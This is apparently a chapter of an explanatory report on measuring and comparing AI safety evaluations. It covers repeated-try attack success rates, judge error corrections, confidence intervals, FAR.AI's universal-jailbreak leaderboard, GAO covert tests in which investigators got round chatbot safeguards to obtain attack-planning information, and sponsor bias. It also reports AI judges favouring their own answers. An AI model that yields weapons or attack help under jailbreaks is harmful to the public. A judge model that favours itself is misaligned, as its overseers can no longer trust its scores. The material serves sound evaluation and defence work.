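Because an attack success rate usually counts goals and not individual attacks, it rises with the number of tries the attacker gets at each goal. Let *p* be the chance that a system fails on one try. The chance that it holds is 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, the chance that it holds *K* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

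1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

| Tries | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 392 | 32.4% | 98.1% | almost 100% |

The last row comes from a real comparison. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested two methods of attacking Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates measured different things. For their own method, Huang and colleagues collected 392 replies to each request and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one for the judge, so the first rate approximates how often at least one of 392 replies succeeds. For the established method, they collected only one reply, so the second rate is how often a single reply succeeds. With 392 replies,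 a method with a 1 percent chance of success per reply could reach a rate of 98 percent.

We can't tell from the published numbers whether the new method was better or worse than the established one. A fairer comparison would have given the established method 392 chances too.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment by Huang and colleagues, who had varied the settings that control how a model picks its words and concluded that some settings made models more vulnerable. For the larger of two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 in almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose sharply in settings that made replies more varied. In those settings, some requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success on each try, so at least one success in 49 tries became likely.

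Two systems with the same average failure rate can have very different failure rates when requests are repeated. Suppose chatbot A has a 1 percent chance of failing on every request, while chatbot B always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the others. Both fail 1 percent of the time on the first try. After 50 tries per request, A has failed at least once on about 40 percent of requests, and B still on only 1 percent. Calculating B's result from its average, as if every request had the same chance of failure, would also give 40 percent, so the evaluator has to measure repeated tries directly or estimate the chance of failure separately for each request.

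Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. Sending each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times, with no attack, succeeded at least once for 83 percent of them. The best of 17 attack methods in the original study scored 88 percent on that model, although with a different judge. A study that allows an attack many tries should therefore allow the plain request the same number of tries.

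Changing the procedure can also reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one attack method beat another, 64 percent to 32 percent, when the first could collect up to 25 replies per request and the second only one. When both could collect up to five, the first lost, 16 percent to 66 percent. The new procedure also changed how the first method searched for a successful wording, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The study found no such reversal in the ranking of models.

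Developers don't count tries in the same way either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one published result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted the tasks on which at least one of 30 tries succeeded, and Google's allowed between 5 and 30 tries depending on the task's difficulty. These three percentages measure different quantities, so they can't be compared directly.

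An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by giving each system the same number of tries, saving every reply in order, and reporting the failure rate after, say, 1, 5 and 50 tries. Readers can then choose the figure that fits the attacker they worry about. Without the saved replies, evaluators often cannot make two published rates comparable, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments.

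### How judge errors distort a comparison

Even if two rates have the same estimand, a judge can make equally safe systems look different. Two numbers describe its errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge marks as failures. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly marks as failures. If *α* is the system's true failure rate, the expected measured rate is:

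measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

The first term covers the failures the judge catches, and the second covers its false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true failure rate of 0.5. The judge classifies 80 percent of each system's replies correctly, but the measured failure rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The table shows the error rates these figures imply, with 200 replies per system.

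| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real failures marked as failures | 76 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Acceptable replies marked as failures | 16 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Replies the judge got right | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Measured failure rate | 92 of 200 (0.46) | 120 of 200 (0.60) |

The judge is stricter with system B, so it catches more of B's failures but also raises more false alarms. Both differences raise B's measured failure rate, but they cancel out in the accuracy figure. A report that a judge is "80 percent accurate on both systems" therefore doesn't show that it is equally strict with both.

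Judges seem to make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that AI judges can favour their own writing. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system, which studies of attacks rarely do.

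When real failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 2 percent, and the judge catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 3 percent of acceptable replies. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge flags 180 of the 200 real failures and 294 of the 9,800 acceptable replies. The measured rate is 4.7 percent, more than double the true rate, and most of the flagged replies are acceptable. Repeated tries make this worse, because each extra reply is another chance for a false alarm.

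### Correcting for judge errors

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

*α* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. For system B, it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. The estimated failure rates are therefore equal, although the measured rates differ by 14 points.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). People first label a sample of replies, the calibration set, and the evaluator compares their labels with the judge's to estimate the two error rates. This assumes the human labels are correct, so the people labeling need to agree beforehand on what counts as phishing.

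The evaluator can also apply the formula to the limit in a claim. In the 10,000-reply example, a true failure rate of 2 percent corresponds to a measured rate of 4.7 percent, so the chatbot meets a 2 percent limit if the judge flags no more than 4.7 percent of replies in the long run. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a statistical test based on this approach. For the test to work, the judge must be more likely to flag a real failure than an acceptable reply.

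The calibration set is a second source of uncertainty. In one of Lee, Zeng and colleagues' examples, the judge correctly labels 90 percent of one kind of answer and 70 percent of the other. Even with an unlimited number of test answers, an evaluator would need about 200 human-labelled calibration answers to estimate the true rate with an interval 10 points wide. An evaluator who runs thousands more requests through a poorly checked judge may gain very little precision.

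For a system that rarely fails, the false positive rate matters most. In Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty, the false positive term has a weight of (1 − *α*)² and the true positive term a weight of *α*². At a failure rate of 2 percent, these are 0.96 and 0.0004, so the evaluator should spend most of the labelling effort on acceptable replies. It may be simpler to have people read every flagged reply, since the judge in the earlier example would flag only about 19 in a test of 400 requests. That removes the false alarms, and reading a sample of the unflagged replies gives some idea of how many failures the judge missed.

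To save money, an evaluator might estimate the judge's error rates on one system and use them for both. In the example with A and B, this makes the comparison worse. With A's error rates, B's corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73. The two systems are equally safe, but the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. Dividing by TPR − FPR enlarges any mismatch, most of all when the judge is poor and its TPR and FPR are close together.

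Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real models, although on exam questions rather than safety tests. Google's Gemma 3 scored 4.8 percentage points higher on biology questions than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. An AI judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (TPR − FPR was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma 3 | 95 percent interval |
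|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 points | |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction identified the wrong model as better, with high confidence. Separate corrections avoided this error, but their interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, a newer method, starts from the human labels and uses the judge's scores only to adjust them, giving the scores less weight when the judge is poor. It identified the better model but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each system, with its uncertainty, and weakening the claim if either value is low or the two clearly differ. With a judge this poor, it is probably better to have people score the answers.

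### Confidence intervals

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the measured failure rate has sampling error, because another set of 400 requests would have produced a slightly different rate. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual calculation. For a failure rate *r* in *n* independent requests, the standard error is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *r*. If the chatbot fails 8 times in 400, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points and the interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 percent.

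Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this method is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. If the system never fails, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the test proved the system perfectly safe. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code. For 8 failures in 400, the Wilson interval is 1.0 to 3.9 percent.

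A measured failure rate of 2 percent doesn't establish a claim of "at most 2 percent" by either method, because the true rate could easily be 3 percent. To support that claim with 95 percent confidence, the chatbot can fail at most 3 times in 400 requests.

### When a test finds no failures

If a system never fails in *n* independent trials, the upper limit for its true failure rate is about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. This is because a system with failure rate *p* passes all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. For example, if a system has no failures in 400 requests, we can rule out failure rates above about 0.75 percent with 95 percent confidence.

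The rule is common in medicine, where a trial may find no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people, but says reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the trial looked for the side effect. Likewise, if an AI judge catches only 75 percent of failures, the limit for 400 requests rises from 0.75 to 1 percent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 40 of the 400 requests were in Spanish, the limit for Spanish is 7.5 percent.

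A reported failure rate of 0 percent means little without the number of trials. If no failures occur, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 6 percent after 50 trials and 0.06 percent after 5,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* points out that the reader also needs to know how the developer rounded, because "0 percent" might mean 2 failures in 500.

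A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers how well a test of 520 requests separates a system with a given failure rate from one with half that rate. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the safer system is almost 14 times as likely to produce a clean result. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the chances of a clean result are 59 and 77 percent, so a clean result is weak evidence about which system the evaluator has. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the 3/*n* rule requires about 300,000 clean trials. Kaur argues that evaluators of very rare harms should use methods that better distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, instead of ever larger sets of requests.

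### Testing both systems on the same requests

Two systems' failure rates can differ even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the evaluator should calculate a confidence interval for the difference. If both systems received the same requests, a paired analysis is usually more precise. Some requests are harder than others for every system, and comparing results request by request removes much of that variation. In this invented example, the chatbot fails on 8 of 400 requests and its rival on 24.

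| | Rival fails | Rival doesn't fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot fails | 6 | 2 |
| Chatbot doesn't fail | 18 | 374 |

The chatbot's lead is 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 6.7 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing and 1.8 to 6.2 points if the evaluator uses it. Using the pairing requires no extra testing. Miller recommends paired analysis wherever possible, although it helps little if the two systems' failures are unrelated.

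An exact test uses only the 20 requests on which the systems differ. If the systems were equally safe, each of these would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would happen about once in 2,500 tests. This is strong evidence that the chatbot fails less often than its rival on the requests tested. The data don't establish the developer's claim of a lead of at least 3 points, because the paired interval includes leads as small as 1.8.

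The more systems an evaluator compares, the more likely it is that some will differ by chance. Five systems make ten pairs, and if all five were equally safe, testing every pair at the usual 5 percent level would still produce at least one false difference roughly 30 percent of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired analysis to several systems at once. Naming the comparison before the test also helps, because it prevents the evaluator from picking the most impressive pair afterwards.

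### Showing that two systems are equally safe

A developer may claim only that its new version is as safe as the old one. A test that finds no significant difference does not show this, since a small test may miss a large difference. The evaluator needs an equivalence test, and must first choose the largest difference in failure rates that would not matter, such as 2 percentage points either way. The versions count as equivalent if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within those bounds.

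Suppose both versions fail on 5 percent of requests. With 100 separate requests for each, the interval for the difference in failure rates runs from about −5 to +5 points, so one version could be much worse. With 1,000 requests each, it runs from about −1.6 to +1.6 points, and the versions pass the equivalence test. The evaluator has to set the bounds before seeing the results, because almost any two systems would count as equivalent if the bounds were wide enough.

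*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a paired design, equivalence bounds fixed in advance, and a check that compares two samples from the same model. Because the check has no real difference to detect, any difference the procedure reports is an error in the procedure.

### Requests that are not independent

All of these calculations assume independent requests. Many benchmarks break this assumption by including several versions of the same request. If a phishing test has 40 scenarios, each worded in ten ways, and the chatbot treats all ten wordings alike, the 400 requests count as only 40 independent requests. If none of them produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/40, or 7.5 percent, not 0.75 percent.

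Real tests usually fall between these extremes. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, but on another reading test the same adjustment added only about 10 percent. Understated standard errors may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates them by 40 to 60 percent, so correct intervals would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

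Five replies to each of 400 requests are not 2,000 independent results, so the evaluator should first combine the replies into one result per request. Extra replies reduce only the error from the model's randomness. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, a second reply to each question cuts the variance by a third, but extra replies can never cut it by more than two thirds, and reducing it further requires new questions.

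When requests are grouped by scenario, the evaluator can calculate a clustered standard error, which accounts for similar results within each scenario. Alternatively, the evaluator can draw whole scenarios at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference between the systems, repeating this thousands of times to see how much the difference varies. Both methods need many scenarios. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions, clustered standard errors gave confidence intervals that were too narrow. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable at every sample size.

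## Comparing safeguards against deliberate attack

The failure rates so far describe how a system responds to a fixed set of requests. An attacker can read each refusal, change the request and try again. Suppose the chatbot refuses 999 in 1,000 ordinary requests for phishing emails but almost never refuses when asked in one unusual way. A test made of ordinary requests would put its failure rate at 0.1 percent, but the rate is close to 100 percent for an attacker who has found that way of asking.

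In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent four leading models plain requests about chemical weapons and explosives, and almost none of the requests got real help from any model. When they added jailbreaks, hundreds worked reliably on two of the models and none did on the other two. A test with only plain requests would have missed most of that difference.

### Matching the testers

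The result of an attack also depends on the attacker, so a fair comparison has to keep the testers' effort, skill, access and budget the same for both systems. If a professional spends a week on the chatbot and a student spends an afternoon on its rival, the rival will probably look safer. Giving both systems the same number of tries doesn't solve this, because the professional makes better use of each one.

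Access is what the testers can see and change. A tester with an ordinary account learns only whether the system answered, while one who can switch off the filter can look for weaknesses in each layer separately. The budget covers computing, subscriptions and paid time.

The order of testing can also affect the results. Testers who attack the chatbot first have better ideas by the time they attack the rival, which makes the rival look weaker. To offset this, the evaluator can split the testers into two groups that test the systems in opposite orders.

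### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 to compare models in this way. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which they tested 1,000 chosen at random and another 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

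The researchers counted an attack only if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one domain, and they call such an attack a universal jailbreak. To save money, they tried each attack on eight requests per domain, tested the promising ones on 24 more, and ran those that still looked promising on the domain's full set of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
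|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated to exceed $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated to exceed $14,200) |

The table also shows why each system has to be attacked with the same skill. If one evaluator had tested Grok with only the random attacks and another had tested Gemini with only the expert's, 6 percent of attacks would have worked on Grok and 46 percent on Gemini, and Grok would have wrongly ranked as more resistant.

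The conditions were nearly identical for all four models. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the others, and first screened Claude and GPT at a medium reasoning setting while the other two ran at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to attack, so this difference put Claude and GPT, the two models that did best, at a disadvantage.

The 75 percent threshold excludes attacks that succeed once by luck. It also excludes an attack that works on half the requests, which may be enough for a criminal with a single question. So a model with no universal jailbreaks may still have given some harmful answers.

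The bar also makes the judge's errors more important. The judge was an AI model that scored each reply in three ways, and FAR.AI's staff checked it against 600 replies they had labelled themselves. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of acceptable replies and missed 23.6 percent of real successes. If it missed that share under every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76 percent and only just clear the bar.

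In biology the judge missed 33 percent of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67 percent and fall below the bar. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. But the judge can't have made success impossible, because the expert's attacks passed the bar in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

The judge's miss rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, at 25 and 23 percent, so they probably don't explain the gap between the two models. The staff could not estimate a miss rate for the Anthropic and OpenAI models because they read 100 replies from an earlier version of each and found no real successes for the judge to miss.

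### Cost as a measure of robustness

The $58 and $278 figures are what FAR.AI spent on the random search for each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. A cost gives some idea of which attackers a safeguard would stop, but percentages like those on Gray Swan's tracker don't show how much an attacker would have to spend.

However, the cost partly reflects what the developer charges. Judging from the figures, FAR.AI spent about $3.70 per random attack on Grok and $5.00 on Gemini. If Google doubled its prices, Gemini would look almost twice as hard to break, even with the same safeguards. The evaluator should therefore publish the number of successful attacks as well as the cost.

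The cost also depends on what the imagined attacker does. Dividing spending by successes counts every jailbreak as equally useful, but a real attacker may need only one and must confirm that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate that includes the cost of confirming a jailbreak and gives less credit for near-duplicates. The last two rows are medians across the five domains.

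| Method | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending divided by jailbreaks found | $58 | $278 |
| Attacker who screens attacks cheaply, then confirms the best | $164 | $393 |
| Attacker who runs the full test on every attack | $925 | $3,300 |

Grok is cheaper to break in every row, so the ranking is much better supported than any particular price. None of these figures includes the work of building the toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't a market price. An attacker without the toolkit might pay far more, and one who copies an existing jailbreak might pay almost nothing.

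### When the search finds nothing

FAR.AI couldn't calculate an average cost per successful attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol because no attacks succeeded, so it used the 3/*n* rule to estimate a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share of all such attacks that would work is probably below 0.3 percent. An attacker who picks at random would then have to try at least 333 on average, and the lower bound is the cost of testing that many.

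The true cost could be $15,000 or $1 million, or no such jailbreak may exist. The bound still allows for as many as 300,000 weaknesses, which is 0.3 percent of 100 million combinations.

A lower bound also depends on how many attacks the testers tried. If FAR.AI had tried only 100 and found nothing, the same calculation would have given roughly a tenth of the price, although the models would have been no weaker. A developer that advertised "it costs $14,200 to break our model" would be treating a number set by the amount of testing as a measurement of its model. The bound cannot rank the two best models either, because Timm and colleagues give the same figure for every model and domain where they found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology.

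The bound applies only to attacks that the testers fixed in advance. FAR.AI left out methods that query the target repeatedly and adapt to its responses, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. The researchers note that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, so the test may have omitted the attacks most likely to succeed against Claude and GPT. Defences reported as strong have often failed against testers who adapt to them.

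### A minimum standard based on peers' defences

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet it with publicly described defences that several companies already use in their products.

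One advantage of such a standard is that it avoids the question of how much security is enough, which requires estimates of who might attack, how capable they are and how much harm they could do. It is much easier to argue that a company should stop well-known attacks that its competitors already stop. A developer that fails to stop them can't easily claim that doing so is impossible.

A shared minimum standard also addresses the problem that attackers can choose which model to use. If three models refuse and a fourth complies, the attacker will use the fourth, so strengthening the weakest model may prevent more harm than improving the best one. FAR.AI suggests governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

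Meeting the standard doesn't show that a model is secure. Version 1.0 omits adaptive attacks, other kinds of misuse and harms that involve no attacker. A developer might also train its model to resist FAR.AI's building blocks without making it harder to break in other ways.

Like any relative standard, this one is only as demanding as the peers' defences. The leaderboard also counts only harmful answers, so a regulator that adopted the standard would need a separate limit on how often a system refuses harmless requests.

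The four models on the leaderboard all run on their developers' servers, where the developers can add filters. FAR.AI wrote many of its test requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An attacker could also use a jailbroken copy, so even if all four companies met the standard, the available model with the weakest safeguards might be one the standard doesn't cover.

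### Existence proofs and the GAO's covert tests

FAR.AI's test estimates how often attacks work and how much it costs to find one that does. In 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, provided an existence proof, showing only that a failure can happen.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bomb attack and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform's safeguards triggered, but the investigators got round them, and in under 12 hours each platform had produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. According to the report's online summary, the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it in hours, while a person might have needed weeks or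 months.

Brinsa (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the GAO investigators began with prewritten prompts, which failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only after adapting to each platform's answers. If they had stopped at the prewritten prompts, GAO would have had no safeguard failures to report.

Brinsa also reports that OpenAI reviewed ChatGPT's 325 replies and judged that three of them, or 0.9 percent, fell short of its current policies. Despite this low rate, the conversation as a whole gave the investigators what they were after, so an evaluator of deliberate attacks should measure whether the attacker reached the goal.

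One successful attempt refutes a claim that a platform's safeguards prevent this kind of misuse, and it can also prompt political action. Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the study, plans hearings on AI risks in early 2027.

The tests can't show which platform is safest. GAO labelled the platforms A to D and didn't publish which was which. Even with the names, readers couldn't rank the platforms, because each faced only one of the two scenarios, and one scenario may have been easier. GAO also tested each platform only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) noted. With one success in one test, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. Anthropic objected to the comparison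 between the models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

GAO's success with Claude and ChatGPT doesn't contradict FAR.AI's finding no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. GAO's investigators adapted to the answers and needed only one plan, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked across a whole domain. GAO also tested the consumer products a few months earlier, and all four companies say they have improved their safeguards since then.

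GAO's method could produce a measurement if investigators repeated it. They had already decided to stop once a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Ten teams of similar skill could each try both scenarios on all four platforms, in random order and with the same stopping rule. That would take 80 tests, and the evaluator could report how many teams succeeded on each platform and how long they took.

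## How a developer's own choice of comparison misleads

The chatbot's developer could publish a comparison that reaches the wrong conclusion even though every figure is accurate. In a self-selected comparison, the party that gains from the outcome chooses the rivals, tests, settings or reported results. Drug companies have run such comparisons for decades, and researchers have measured how much the results favour the sponsor.

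### Evidence from drug trials

Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Drug companies had funded 33 of the 42 reports they found. They removed the drug names and doses from 30 abstracts and asked two physicians, who didn't know the sponsors, which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 abstracts, it was the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs therefore reached opposite conclusions, depending on which manufacturer had paid for them.

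Two members of the team then read the full reports to look for choices that could have helped the sponsor. Evidence from the mid-1990s suggested that the best dose of risperidone was 4 to 8 mg a day, with more side effects above that, but several trials sponsored by competitors allowed up to 12 mg. Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg. Reports also tended to cover the sponsor's good results in detail and bad ones in a brief sentence at the end, if at all. Heres and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative because they could not prove that any of these choices changed a result.

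A later study, Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), helps to separate the sponsor's influence from the quality of its drug by examining psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs under different funders. A drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that only Effexor's manufacturer funded, but in one of the three with other funding.

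Most of the difference arose because trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well. Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors gained from the recorded features of trials, such as dose or length, which weakens the case that doses explain the pattern. Companies did choose weaker drugs for comparison, but the 49 percent figure excludes that advantage because it compares trials of the same drugs.

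Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined evidence from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on effectiveness, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The data on harms were too sparse to show whether sponsorship made a difference. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the bias, and sponsored studies did better on blinding (hiding from participants or staff who gets which treatment). A buyer who asks only whether a test was carefully run could therefore miss this kind of bias.

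These numbers may not carry over to AI. But a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, while an AI developer can repeat a 400-request test in an afternoon and so has many more chances to get a result it likes.

### Eight choices to check

| Choice | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or weak rivals | The report omits the rival's version, or a better version was available on the test date | The version and test date, and a rerun against the strongest current rival |
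| Unequal settings | The report gives full settings for only one system | The settings, number of tries and computing limits for each system |
| Full product against a bare model | One side of the table names a product and the other names a model | Product against product, and model against model |
| Home-made test items | No outsider has seen the items, or the rival does much worse than on other tests | Sample items, the rule for selecting them, and results on an outsider's test |
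| A favourable judge | The judge is the developer's own model or a close relative | A second judge from another company, and human labels for both systems |
| Tuning on public items | The system does much better on public items than on new ones | Results on new items of the same kind |
| Stopping when ahead | The test ends at an odd number, such as 237 requests, without explanation | The planned number of requests and the rule for stopping |
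| Reporting only wins | A test in last year's report is missing from this year's | A list of every comparison the developer ran, with its result |

None of these signs proves that the developer intended to mislead. Researchers with nothing to sell also test outdated models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and measured how far the tested models were behind the best one available. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was smaller, at 3.5 points, in the 746 papers that stated when the testing took place and could be scored. Some researchers had tested a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, when a stronger model from the same family was already available.

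A model's settings can matter as much as its version. Scale AI's version of Nemotron had a much worse risk score with reasoning off. A competitor that wanted to beat it could switch reasoning off, perhaps to "keep costs equal", and report the result accurately. Only 21 percent of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

A developer can create a lead in the same way by comparing its product with a rival's bare model. With the invented failure rates from the sensitivity table, the developer could compare its product (2 percent) with the rival's API (7 percent) and advertise a 5-point lead, even though the lead between the two APIs is only 1 point.

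### Choosing and tuning on the test items

A developer that writes its own test can make an equally safe rival look much worse. Suppose the developer's chatbot and a rival each fail on 5 percent of phishing requests, and their failures are unrelated. The developer tries thousands of draft requests on the rival, then builds a test from 100 that the rival failed and 300 chosen at random. The rival will fail on about 115 of the 400 (29 percent) and the developer's chatbot on about 20 (5 percent). This can happen even if nobody plans to cheat, for example if the engineers collect requests known to break other products.

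Readers could detect some of this from sample questions, but developers often don't provide them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological risks with a reporting checklist. None of the reports included sample questions. Developers have a reason to withhold dangerous material, so the study suggests that they show the full details to an independent third party, who can publicly vouch for the testing.

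Public test items have the opposite weakness, because the developer can train on them. Test contamination occurs when test items, or close copies, get into a model's training data. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to OpenAI's models over about a year. So an evaluator who never publishes a test may still reveal it to the developer by running it on the developer's servers.

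An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much tuning can help. The researchers trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar questions. The win rate rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 49.9 percent with 70 percent Arena data. Adding Arena data brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

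Training on items similar to those in a test isn't wrong in itself, since a developer that wants its chatbot to refuse phishing requests has to train it on some. But the chatbot should also refuse new requests, and only a test with new items can show whether it does.

### Judges that favour their own model

If the developer's own model decides which replies count as failures, it may judge its own replies too leniently. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency by having eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank each answer got from its own model with its average rank from the other seven. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality can't explain a difference between them.

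All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing the models' names reduced this bias by only about 0.09 places, so hiding the names is not enough to correct it.

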